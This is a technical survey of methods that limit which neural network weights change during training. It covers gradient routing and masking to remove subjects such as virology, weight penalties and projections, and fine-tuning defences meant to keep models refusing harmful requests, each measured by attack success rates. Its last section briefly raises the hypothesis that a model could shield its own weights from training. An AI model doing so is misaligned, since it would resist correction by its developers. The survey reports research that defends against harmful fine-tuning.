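A mixture-of-experts model needs no task label, because a component called a router sends each token to a few of many "expert" blocks. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) uses this routing to train only a selected set of experts for one language, with everything else frozen. The output for a text in another language stays the same if none of its tokens reach a trained expert. If some do, the output can change, so the protection depends on how well the router separates the languages.

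### Routing what the model learns

A mask can also depend on the training example, so that virology articles might train different weights from cookery articles. Developers usually do this to collect one kind of knowledge in a known part of the network, so that they can delete it later.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by multiplying the backward signal at chosen points by a number that depends on the example. In PyTorch, a layer's output a becomes

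m·a + (1 − m)·detach(a)

The two terms add up to a, so the forward pass is unchanged, but only the first term passes gradients back. If m is 0, no gradient from the example reaches earlier weights through this point.

In a 303-million-parameter language model, Cloud and colleagues routed every occurrence of "California" to a single entry of the list of numbers that the layers share. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Routed examples create useful features in the chosen region, and these features then help to predict related text that nobody labelled. This reduces the error on that text, which shrinks the gradient that would otherwise have trained other weights to do the same thing.

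Absorption matters because the alternative, filtering unwanted text out of the training data, works only on text someone has identified. Cloud and colleagues compared the two on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, trying to remove stories that mention forests or trees. They added extra neurons, routed the forest stories to them and deleted the neurons after training. This removed more than filtering did when only some of the forest stories had labels. When all of them had labels, filtering held up better against retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much text they routed.

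Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first the deletion harmed general performance more than virology performance. They then fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps to repair it and retrained it on two virology examples to see how easily the knowledge came back. The loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on virology and 0.03 higher on web text, which makes perplexity about 20% and 3% worse, respectively. The knowledge was clearly concentrated in the deleted neurons, but the model was far from losing all its knowledge of virology.

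### Masking weight gradients instead of signals

Cutting the backward signal at a layer's output changes the gradients of earlier weights that the developer wanted to train, and it doesn't protect the weights after the cut. In the two-weight network, the example still updates w2 when the signal is cut at w1·x.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore let the backward pass run normally and then set the gradients of chosen weights to zero, a method they call selective gradient masking. They reserved a few units and one attention head per layer for the knowledge to be removed, and divided the training text into three groups:

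- Text labelled for removal passes through the whole network but trains only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe trains the other weights, with the reserved ones set to zero in the forward pass.
- Unlabelled text trains everything.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero for good. In one experiment, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish. To measure leakage, they left some Spanish text unlabelled and estimated how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish as well as their model did after the removal. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, an ordinary model would have to read 965,000 tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% for unlabelled shares up to 40%,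 and was lower in larger models across the sizes they tested (8 to 64 million parameters). Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

Even perfect labels would not guarantee zero leakage. Unlabelled English text also passes through the reserved weights, so what those weights have learned from Spanish affects the gradients of all the other weights. In this experiment, both languages also trained the table that turns tokens into numbers, and that table stayed in the model.

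The second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Afterwards the model predicted biology articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1% of the computation. Its general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation. On neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, it matched one trained with 38% less. The equivalent reduction on those subjects was 7% when a filter removed only biology articles, and 67% when the filter removed the neighbouring subjects too.

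Shilov and colleagues then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to teach the model biology again. This was about two-thirds of all the biology in the training set, and the same amount that a model trained on strictly filtered data needed. A model that had learned biology normally and then been treated with RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training, needed only 13 million.

Even before the deletion, the model was poor at biology, equivalent to an ordinary model with 85% less training, because so few weights had been allowed to learn it. This would make the complete model less useful to trusted biologists if a developer offered it to them and gave everyone else the reduced one. Reserving more units and loosening the masks cut the training shortfall from 85% to 30%, but the deletion then removed somewhat less of the model's ability in biology.

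### Modules that can be switched off

The main follow-up, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to offer several versions of one model. The method adds a small module to every feed-forward block for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Virology text, for example, passes through the general weights and the virology module. The module trains on every batch of this text, while the general weights train on only some batches and are frozen for the rest. In the main experiment, with 800 million parameters, the general weights trained on half the batches. Each group of weights has its own AdamW optimiser, so training can skip a frozen group's step entirely and keep momentum and weight decay from changing its weights.

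Letting the general weights learn from some virology batches is deliberate. Roland and colleagues explain that freezing these weights more often makes the module isolate its subject better, but the complete model then learns the subject less well.

When all the text had correct labels, switching modules off worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data and used a fifth of the computation. LoRA adapters on a frozen base model that had never seen the four subjects did about as well. This method is simpler and has an exact guarantee for labelled text, because removing the adapter leaves the base model unchanged.

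When Roland and colleagues hid half the labels, the modular model removed virology better than filtering or LoRA did. They scored each model by how far into its training an ordinary model reached the same loss, so a lower score on a removed subject means better removal. The modular model scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85 because unlabelled virology text had trained their general weights. A model that lacks virology can still score fairly high, because it can learn from other text much of what it takes to predict a virology paper. Several modules could also be active at once without making the model worse, whereas adding LoRA adapters together generally degraded it.

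Removal became more thorough as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. The retraining attack in these tests used only about half a million tokens. In concurrent work, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) used sparse masks to isolate individual facts instead of broad subjects.

All these results on language models come from measuring how well a model predicts text, and nobody has yet shown that the separation lasts through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the modular work, has not applied it to its Claude models. Anthropic warns that some dangerous skills may overlap so heavily with general knowledge that neither filtering nor modules can cleanly separate the two.

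## Penalties and projections that limit changes instead of forbidding them

A mask either lets a weight train freely or freezes it, whereas penalties and projections limit how weights can change. A penalty raises the loss as a weight moves away from its old value, and a projection lets the weights move only in combinations that should not change the old behaviour. Both restrict learning less than freezing the same weights would, but they usually preserve the old behaviour only approximately.

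### Elastic weight consolidation

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns a new task, they add a term to its loss:

L(w) = L_new(w) + Σ_i (λ/2)·F_i·(w_i − w_i,old)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, w_i,old is the weight's value after the old task, F_i measures how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight.

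Suppose the new task's loss depends on a single weight as (a/2)·(w − w_new)². This is a bowl with its lowest point at w_new, and a sets how strongly the new data pull the weight there. The penalty adds a second bowl around w_old. The weight comes to rest where the two slopes cancel:

a·(w − w_new) + λF·(w − w_old) = 0

w = (a·w_new + λF·w_old) / (a + λF)

The result is an average of w_old and w_new, weighted by λF and a respectively. With w_old = 0, w_new = 1 and λF = 9, the weight ends at 0.1 if a = 1 and at 0.9 if a = 81. The same penalty can therefore keep a weight close to its old value on one dataset and let it move most of the way to its new value on another. Setting λF to 0 gives ordinary training, and freezing is the limit as λF goes to infinity.

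A developer can't reach that limit just by raising λ. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from its resting point by 1 − η·(a + λF). With η = 0.1 and a = 1, this factor falls below −1 once λF exceeds 19, and the weight then overshoots its resting point and ends up further from it on every step. A developer who wants no movement can freeze the weight instead.

A penalty also differs from shrinking the gradient, as Serrà and colleagues did with their nearly binary masks. A penalty changes the value a weight settles at, while multiplying the weight's gradient by 0.01 only slows it down, so with enough steps it still reaches w_new.

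### Which weights get the stiff springs

The importance F_i comes from Fisher information. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines it as the squared derivative, with respect to the weight, of the log probability that the model gives to the right answer, averaged over the data. In the two-weight network, with w1 = 2, w2 = 0.5 and x = 1, this equals the squared derivative of the output if the targets scatter around the output with a variance of 1. F is then 0.25 for w1 and 4 for w2, so the spring on w2 is 16 times as stiff.

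Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, making each new task by applying one random shuffle of the pixels to every image. With plain gradient descent, the network quickly forgot the first task. An equally stiff penalty on every weight protected the first task much better, but the network could no longer learn the second properly. When F set the stiffness, the network learned the second task well and retained the first.

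They also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or above. With ordinary training, the total score never reached 1 out of 10. The penalty let the network learn several games, although the total stayed below that of ten separate networks. The network also had some separate offsets and scales for each game, so the penalty wasn't the only protection against forgetting.

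A check by Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggests why the protection is incomplete. They added random noise to the weights of a network that had learned a single game. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so F does carry information about which weights matter. But noise confined to changes that were completely harmless according to F did about as much damage as the noise that mostly spared the important weights, when it should have done none. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights don't matter.

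In the two-weight network, this can happen when w1 = 0 and w2 = 0.5. The output is then 0 whatever the value of w2, so w2 gets an F of 0 and no penalty for changing. Training may then raise w2 to 50. If w1 later changes from 0 to 0.1, the output for x = 1 becomes 5, whereas with the old w2 it would have been 0.05. F describes the network at its old weights and becomes less accurate as the weights move.

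### Moving only in harmless directions

Penalties that treat each weight separately also ignore how weights work in combination. If the output depends only on the product of w1 and w2, doubling w1 and halving w2 leaves the output unchanged, but the penalty still applies to both changes. Projection methods constrain combinations of weight changes directly.

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) proposes storing the gradient of the network's output for each old example. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter that output fastest. From every later update, the method removes the part that lies along any stored direction. If the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the stored directions, this amounts to multiplying the update by

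P = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix.

In the two-weight network, the output's gradient at w1 = 2, w2 = 0.5 and x = 1 is (0.5, 2). The only direction perpendicular to it is (2, −0.5), up to scale. Moving t times along that direction gives w1 = 2 + 2t and w2 = 0.5 − 0.5t, so the output is

(2 + 2t)·(0.5 − 0.5t) = 1 − t²

At t = 0.1 the output is 0.99, still close to 1. At t = 1 it is 0, and the old behaviour is gone even though every step satisfied the constraint. *SketchOGD* (2023) describes the protection as local. Recomputing the stored gradient after each step would remove most of the error, but this needs the old data, and the method is meant for cases where those data are no longer available.

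In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that orthogonal gradient descent is robust to forgetting in a theoretical setting where networks are so wide that the gradients it uses stay practically constant during training. In real networks these gradients do change, and they found that this affects how well the method works.

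The other obstacle is the memory needed to store gradients. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the requirement as N·d numbers for N gradients and d weights. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, and 1,000 gradients take 14 TB.

### Projecting layer by layer

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) describes a method that uses the inputs to each layer and needs less memory. If a layer computes y = Wx, every row of the gradient for W is a multiple of x. The method therefore only has to store the main directions of the old inputs as the columns of U and multiply each update ΔW on the right by P = I − UUᵀ. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, U can't be larger than 4,096 × 4,096, however many examples there were.

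Suppose the only old input to a layer is x = (1, 0). Then U is x, and P sets the first entry of every row of a weight change to zero. If a training step would change a row of W by (3, 5), the projected change is (0, 5), and the layer's response to x changes by 0·1 + 5·0 = 0. Unlike the result for stored output gradients, this holds exactly for steps of any size, because a layer's response is linear in its own weights.

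The result depends on x staying the same. If training alters an earlier layer so that the old example now arrives as (1, 0.1), the change of (0, 5) shifts the response by 5·0.1 = 0.5. Projecting every layer prevents this, for the same reason that a self-contained subnetwork keeps its output, but only if U covers the old inputs completely. Developers usually keep only the main directions in U, which leaves room to learn the new task. Each layer then passes slightly altered values to the next, and the errors can build up.

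In this example P has the same effect as a mask that freezes the first weight of every row. Unlike a mask, a projection can also keep a sum of weights fixed while each of them changes, because U can point in any direction. As with PackNet, though, the capacity for further learning runs out. Once the old inputs span all of a layer's dimensions, P is zero and the layer is frozen.

The optimiser can also break a projection's guarantee. For the old input (1, 2), a projected gradient might be (2, −1), and a step along it does not change the response because 2·1 − 1·2 = 0. But Adam rescales each entry separately, so its first step is proportional to (1, −1), which does change the response. The developer should therefore apply the projection to the optimiser's final update, as with a mask.

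### Estimating the directions that safety depends on

Nobody can list all the inputs a language model ought to refuse, so researchers have to estimate which directions matter for safety. *Safe LoRA* (2024) takes them from the difference V between the weights of an aligned chat model and those of its base model. After ordinary LoRA training, it projects the adapter's contribution onto the directions that V spans, on the assumption that changes of the same kind as safety training are unlikely to undo it. It chooses which layers to project by applying a threshold to the similarity between a layer's update before and after projection. *SafeMERGE* (2025) had to tune this threshold between 0.1 and 1.0.

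The standard formula for such a projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, simplifies to the identity matrix if V is square and invertible, as the difference between two trained square matrices generally is. The projection then removes nothing, so an implementation needs an approximation. *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides VVᵀ by a constant, which favours the directions that alignment changed most without fully removing the others.

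Han and colleagues applied this only to neurons that were important on harmful prompts and unimportant on harmless ones. They fine-tuned a Llama-3 8B model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of its answers to harmful prompts from 1 to 10. The average was 3.95 after LoRA alone, 2.18 with Safe LoRA and 1.94 with their method, and maths accuracy stayed between 52% and 54%. On a keyword test, however, Safe LoRA barely lowered the attack success rate, from 58% with LoRA alone to 57%, while their method lowered it to 45%.

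Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, do almost the opposite of Safe LoRA. They keep the adapter's contribution out of the safety directions instead of inside them. Their layer uses

W' = W + C·(BA − B₀A₀), with C = I − UUᵀ

where BA is the adapter and B₀A₀ its starting value. U holds the 32 main directions of the layer's outputs on about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses. C stays fixed, so the adapter can't add anything along those 32 directions. Unlike gradient projection memory, this doesn't hold the layer's response to a harmful prompt still, because the response can change in all the other directions.

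They fine-tuned four models on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and measured the attack success rate on harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, with another model as the judge. These are the results for adapters of rank 16:

| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
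| Llama-3.1-Instruct 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

In a separate experiment on commonsense questions, Llama-2-chat 7B reached an average accuracy of 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA. Part of SaLoRA's accuracy comes from a special choice of starting values for the adapter. Without it, SaLoRA did worse than LoRA, probably because C also interferes with useful gradients. The safety results may be somewhat too favorable, since the prompts used to build U came from the same collection as the test prompts.

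### A penalty on leaving the alignment directions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, turned the idea behind Safe LoRA into a penalty that acts during training:

L = L_task + λ·‖(I − C)·ΔW‖²

Here C projects onto the alignment directions, so the penalty applies to the part of the update outside them. The main comparison across tasks used Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on four datasets, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The average attack success rate was 35.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 14.5% with Safe LoRA and 6.9% with AsFT. Task accuracy was 63.1%, 62.2% and 65.6%, respectively.

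They argue that safe models lie in a "narrow safety basin". When they moved Llama-2's weights along the alignment direction, the model stayed safe for 13 times the distance it did along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. They also found that the harmful direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, so they penalise all weight changes perpendicular to the alignment direction.

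The last step is weak. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so useful updates are probably nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction too. The experiment compared the alignment direction with one picked because it breaks safety, so it provides little evidence about the other perpendicular directions. Strongly penalizing all of them could come close to freezing the model.

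Later tests partly support this. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* reports that AsFT cut the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20.8% to 5.3% after training on GSM8K, but maths accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Gemma-2 9B, accuracy was 36.6% with AsFT and 69.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen-2.5 7B, AsFT did not reduce accuracy, but it did not improve safety either.

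### Freezing coefficients in a rotated weight space

The same paper proposes WSR-Tune, which freezes combinations of weights. Suppose a unit has weights (2, 0) and safety depends on its response to the input (1, 1), which is 2. Freezing the first weight doesn't protect this response, because training can raise the second weight to 3 and the response to 5. But one can also describe the unit by the sum of its weights, 2, and their difference, also 2. If the sum is frozen and training raises the difference to 8, the weights become (5, −3), but the response to (1, 1) is still 2.

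WSR-Tune does this on a large scale:

1. Run the model on harmful prompts with safe refusals and record the inputs to each selected layer.
2. Find the main directions U of these inputs and rewrite the weight matrix as W̃ = WU. Each entry of W̃ is then a combination of original weights.
3. Score each entry by the size of its gradient on the safety examples.
4. Freeze the top 10% and train the rest.

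The layer's response to the safety examples isn't exactly fixed, because the frozen entries are scattered over W̃ and don't fill whole columns. Still, on Llama-2-7B-Chat the attack success rate was 6.9%, compared with 20.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, and maths accuracy was 39.0%, compared with 41.2%. On the 13B version, the attack success rate was 1.4%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, and maths accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 45.9%.

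It is less clear how much of this is due to the rotation. Freezing the highest-scoring original weights, without any rotation, lowered the attack success rate on the 7B model to 9.2% and left accuracy at 40.4%. Adding the rotation lowered the attack success rate by another 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points. The share of frozen entries also made little difference, since freezing only 1% of them gave an attack success rate of 6.8%. Perhaps a few entries account for most of the effect, or perhaps AdamW takes different steps in the rotated space because it rescales each coefficient separately. A run with the rotation but no freezing would help distinguish these explanations.

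### Constraining the output

Developers can also leave the weights unconstrained and penalise changes in the output. Trainable weights can compensate for frozen ones, but they can't avoid an output penalty, because it rises whichever weights caused the change. However, the penalty measures these changes only on the text used in training.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) used a very simple penalty, the squared difference between the old and new logits of tokens common in refusals ("I", "cannot" and "can't"). When they applied it to "I" alone, Llama-2-chat 7B had an attack success rate of 0.0% after training on Alpaca with rank-32 adapters, compared with 31.7% for plain LoRA. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 0.0% and 62.3%. Each training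 step took 1.34 times as long because the original model also has to process every batch.

Keeping a token's logit fixed doesn't fix its probability, which also depends on the other logits. If a refusal token has a logit of 3 and its only competitor has 1, the refusal token has a probability of 88%. If training raises the competitor's logit to 5, that probability falls to 12%, but the penalty stays at zero because the refusal token's logit hasn't changed. Bach and Tran found that penalising randomly chosen tokens also improved safety, and they aren't sure why. The penalty may work in part by keeping the whole model closer to its old state.

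In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) selected the 50 tokens whose probability on harmful prompts was highest in the aligned model relative to the base model. Adding 5 to these tokens' logits in a base model cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random tokens had almost no effect. Their method, PACT, penalises differences between the old and new models' probabilities for these 50 tokens.

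The largest improvement came from changing what the new model has to match, even though the paper's title emphasizes focusing on a few tokens. On a news classification task with 10% harmful data, a penalty on all tokens left an attack success rate of 73% on the HarmBench collection. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the rate to 69%, giving more weight to the more important ones lowered it to 51.5%, and changing what the new model has to match lowered it to 10.5%. The old model's predictions on a harmful training example are a poor target because the beginning of a harmful answer is already in place, which lowers the model's probability of refusing. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions the old model makes when it is given only the answer so far, without the prompt.

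Wang and colleagues compared several methods on four models, using 4,500 maths problems and 500 harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench:

| Method | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 16.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 77.0% | 87.0% | 94.5% | 86.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 13.0% | 9.0% | 44.5% | 57.0% |
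| AsFT | 7.0% | 95.0% | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| PACT | 4.0% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 14.5% |

PACT's maths accuracy was within about two points of ordinary fine-tuning on three of the models and four points higher on Gemma-2. AsFT gave 7% on one Llama model and 95% on another. Methods often do worse in a competitor's tests than in their developers' own, but that alone can hardly explain so large a difference. Even PACT left Qwen-2.5 answering four times as many harmful requests as before. A good result on one model is evidently weak evidence that a method will work on another.

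### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Methods such as Safe LoRA and AsFT would work best if safety depended on a different set of directions from those that useful tasks need. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They identified the main directions of the change from base model to aligned model, and of the change made by a separate round of pure safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on maths, harmful answers, or a mixture.

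Harmful and useful updates had the same share of their size within the candidate directions. Keeping only that part of an update, rather than an equally large random part, made maths training more effective and harmful training more harmful. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect on the model.

They also tried to remove the harm from models trained on data in which 20% of the examples were harmful. For Qwen-2.5 7B, this training had raised maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Projecting away half of the directions lowered harmfulness to between 1.46 and 1.60, but also lowered accuracy to 75% or 76%. The results were similar whether they chose the directions from the alignment update or at random.

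A third experiment compared the main directions of different updates. The alignment update overlapped with the harmful update less than the useful update did. If safety had its own subspace, safety training and harmful training should both act on it, and their updates should overlap strongly. Similarly, the models' internal responses to two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently resemble each other more than they resembled the responses to maths questions.

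This is good evidence against a clean linear split, at least for directions derived from weight differences, and it undercuts the reasoning behind Safe LoRA and AsFT. It doesn't rule out every projection, though. Ponkshe and colleagues removed parts of an update after training, when the maths skill was already stored there. If a constraint applies during training, the model may be able to learn the same skill in other directions. Protecting shared directions also does little harm to useful tasks if there are few of them. SaLoRA blocks 32 directions per layer, out of 4,096 in the attention layers of Llama-2 7B, which leaves more than 4,000 for useful tasks even if they would normally use all 32.

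## Weights that receive no gradient

Some weights don't change during training even though nobody froze, masked or penalised them. Their gradient is zero because, on the training data, a small change to any one of them wouldn't change the output. This can happen to weights connected to units that have switched off or are stuck at an extreme value, and wherever the network multiplies several zeros together.

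### Inactive and saturated units

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add up their weighted inputs and an offset, then output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, if a ReLU has a single input with a weight of 2 and an offset of −3, and every training input lies between 0 and 1, the sum lies between −3 and −1. The unit therefore outputs 0 for every training input, and researchers call it dead. Its weight and offset get no gradient because a slight change to either leaves the output at 0. The weights leading out of the unit get none either, because their gradients are proportional to its output.

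A tanh unit squeezes its sum into the range from −1 to 1, and its curve flattens at both ends. At a sum of 10, the slope is less than a hundred-millionth, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1 and the slope to exactly 0. The unit is then saturated, and its incoming weights stop training. Its outgoing weights can still train because the unit's output is not 0.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, proved that gradient descent leaves a unit's incoming weights fixed for as long as its activation function has zero slope on every input the unit receives. They also proved that cloned units, which compute the same value as each other, keep doing so even as their weights change, so the network can't use them to learn different things.

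Deliberately freezing one layer can kill units in the next. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) trained agents to play Atari games with the first three layers frozen at random starting values. The first trainable layer had 64 ReLUs, and in Pong only 3 to 6 were still active at the end. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that hardly changes, so the frozen layers produce nearly the same large numbers every time, and a unit tends to be on for all screens or off for all screens. Subtracting the average screen from every input kept 59 to 63 units active, and the agents reached a training score of 18 out of 21 within 5 million steps. Without the subtraction, none had reached that score in 50 million steps. But in Norton's earlier and much longer runs, agents with 3 to 8 active units still became experts at Pong.

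### Products of zeros

Zilly, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning*, studied weights that block each other's gradients. The simplest example is f = w1·w2·w3·x. With the loss ½(f − y)², where y is the target, the gradient of w1 is

(f − y)·x·w2·w3

The gradient of each of the weights w1, w2 and w3 contains the product of the other two. If at least two of the weights are zero, all three products are zero, so all three gradients are zero whatever the target. If only w1 is zero, it still gets a gradient and can move away from zero.

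The same arithmetic explains why LoRA starts only one of its two matrices, A and B, at zero. If both were zero, neither would ever get a nonzero gradient.

Weights in a real network are more often close to zero than exactly zero, and what happens to them depends on weight decay. Suppose x = 1, the target is 3 and all three weights have the same small positive value w. Leaving out the learning rate, the loss pushes each weight up by about 3w², while weight decay pulls it down by λw. The push wins only if w is larger than λ/3. With λ = 0.001, three weights of 0.001 grow, but three weights of 0.0001 shrink back towards zero. Zilly and colleagues derived the general result by keeping only the terms that matter very close to zero:

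dw_i/dt = −ηλ·w_i

Only the decay is left, so zero is locally stable and weights that start near it return to it.

In f = w1·w2·x, when both weights equal a small positive value w, the loss gradient's push away from zero is about 3w and weight decay's pull toward zero is λw. Both are proportional to w, so the weights grow from any small positive value as long as λ is below 3. In a larger network, the push depends on the error left by the other weights. If those weights already fit the data, the pair stays near zero, but a new task with a larger error can move it away from zero.

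In *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) proved a matching result for whole networks without nonlinear functions. With weight decay, setting all weights to zero is always a local minimum if the network has at least two hidden layers, and therefore at least three factors. With one hidden layer, it is a minimum only if the decay is strong compared with the signal in the data.

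Without weight decay, zero is no longer a minimum in such networks, but training can still take a long time to move the weights away from it. According to *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017), linear networks can have saddle points with no downhill curvature only if they have more than one hidden layer. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no decay, a pair of weights takes about 35 steps to grow from 0.0001 to 1, while three weights take about 33,000.

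### Mutually frozen weights in image networks

In an image network, the three factors can be a filter, the batch-normalisation scale that multiplies its output, and the weights in the next layer that are applied to that output. Zilly and colleagues trained ResNet18 and All-CNN on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with weight decay between 0 and 0.005. Mutually frozen weights appeared only at the higher weight-decay settings. Their number grew during training, and in ResNet18 they formed in the early layers soon after training began.

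To test whether weights that receive no gradient do harm, part of an All-CNN was set to zero before training. The table shows the network's accuracy after training, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Weights set to zero | 50% | 80% | 92% | 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered, with identity filters added | 92.1% | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| Scattered | 92.1% | 89.2% | 77.7% | 67.0% |
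| Matching groups of three | 87.8% | 84.9% | 65.2% | 14.0% |

An identity filter passes its input on unchanged, so no weight connects only to zeros in the neighbouring layer. The arrangement of the zeros evidently matters more than their number. But identity filters also let the signal pass easily through the whole network, which probably helps training by itself, so the first row may overstate how harmless scattered zeros are.

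Zilly and colleagues then tried to free the frozen weights of trained networks before training the networks on a new task. Their reset adds a small multiple of the identity and a little noise to every filter, and raises the batch-normalisation scales. Across ten changes of task, such as from house numbers to CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy by 0 to 1.5 percentage points. When an All-CNN moved from blurred to sharp photographs, average accuracy was 88.7% with the reset and 83.1% without, although the runs without it varied widely. The reset made results worse when there was little new data.

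These gains may not have come from freeing weights. A ResNet18 without trainable scales had no frozen weights, yet its accuracy still rose from 85.1% to 87.4% with the reset. AlexNet, which also had no trainable scales or frozen weights, gained nothing, as expected if the reset helps by freeing weights. The learning rate also differed in some comparisons. For the move from ImageNet to pictures of clothing, it was 0.05 with the reset and 0.003 without.

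Turning off weight decay would prevent the problem, but weight decay usually improves accuracy. When training started with blurred photographs, the best compromise was weak decay at first and stronger decay once training included sharp ones.

### Loss of plasticity

Networks that have trained for a long time often learn new material less well than fresh ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. It can occur even without catastrophic forgetting.

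Dead units often appear as a network loses its ability to learn new tasks. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) trained an image network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. They tracked each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs for which it is on. As accuracy fell from task to task, most firing rates sank towards zero. Units that were on for almost every input were also a problem, since a ReLU that never switches off is just a linear function. The researchers gave each unit an adjustable threshold and used a simple rule, without gradients, to move it whenever the unit's firing rate left a target range. This worked at least as well as methods that reset little-used units.

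But dead units can't fully explain plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, cycled language models of 5 to 314 million parameters repeatedly through eight languages and regularly tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned it more slowly, but the decline began later in larger models. Their fitted formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer were nearly silent. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, even though its share of nearly silent units stopped rising early. These models also use a smooth variant of the ReLU, so a nearly silent unit can still get a small gradient.

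Weight decay may even help language models adapt. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models pretrained with more than the usual decay of 0.1 learned these tasks better, even though some of them had been worse at predicting text before fine-tuning. The best value was 1.0 for shorter pretraining and 0.3 for longer. The benefits of stronger decay outweighed any harm from weights it may have trapped, so the finding that decay freezes weights in small image networks does not reliably predict how well a language model will learn.

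### Why the protection is fragile

Weights that receive no gradient are a poor substitute for frozen ones, partly because they contribute little to the model's output. On the training data, a dead unit outputs 0, a saturated unit outputs a constant, and a product of zeros adds nothing. One hypothesis is that a model might shield some of its own weights from training, but the zero gradients described here were all side effects of ordinary training or introduced by researchers.

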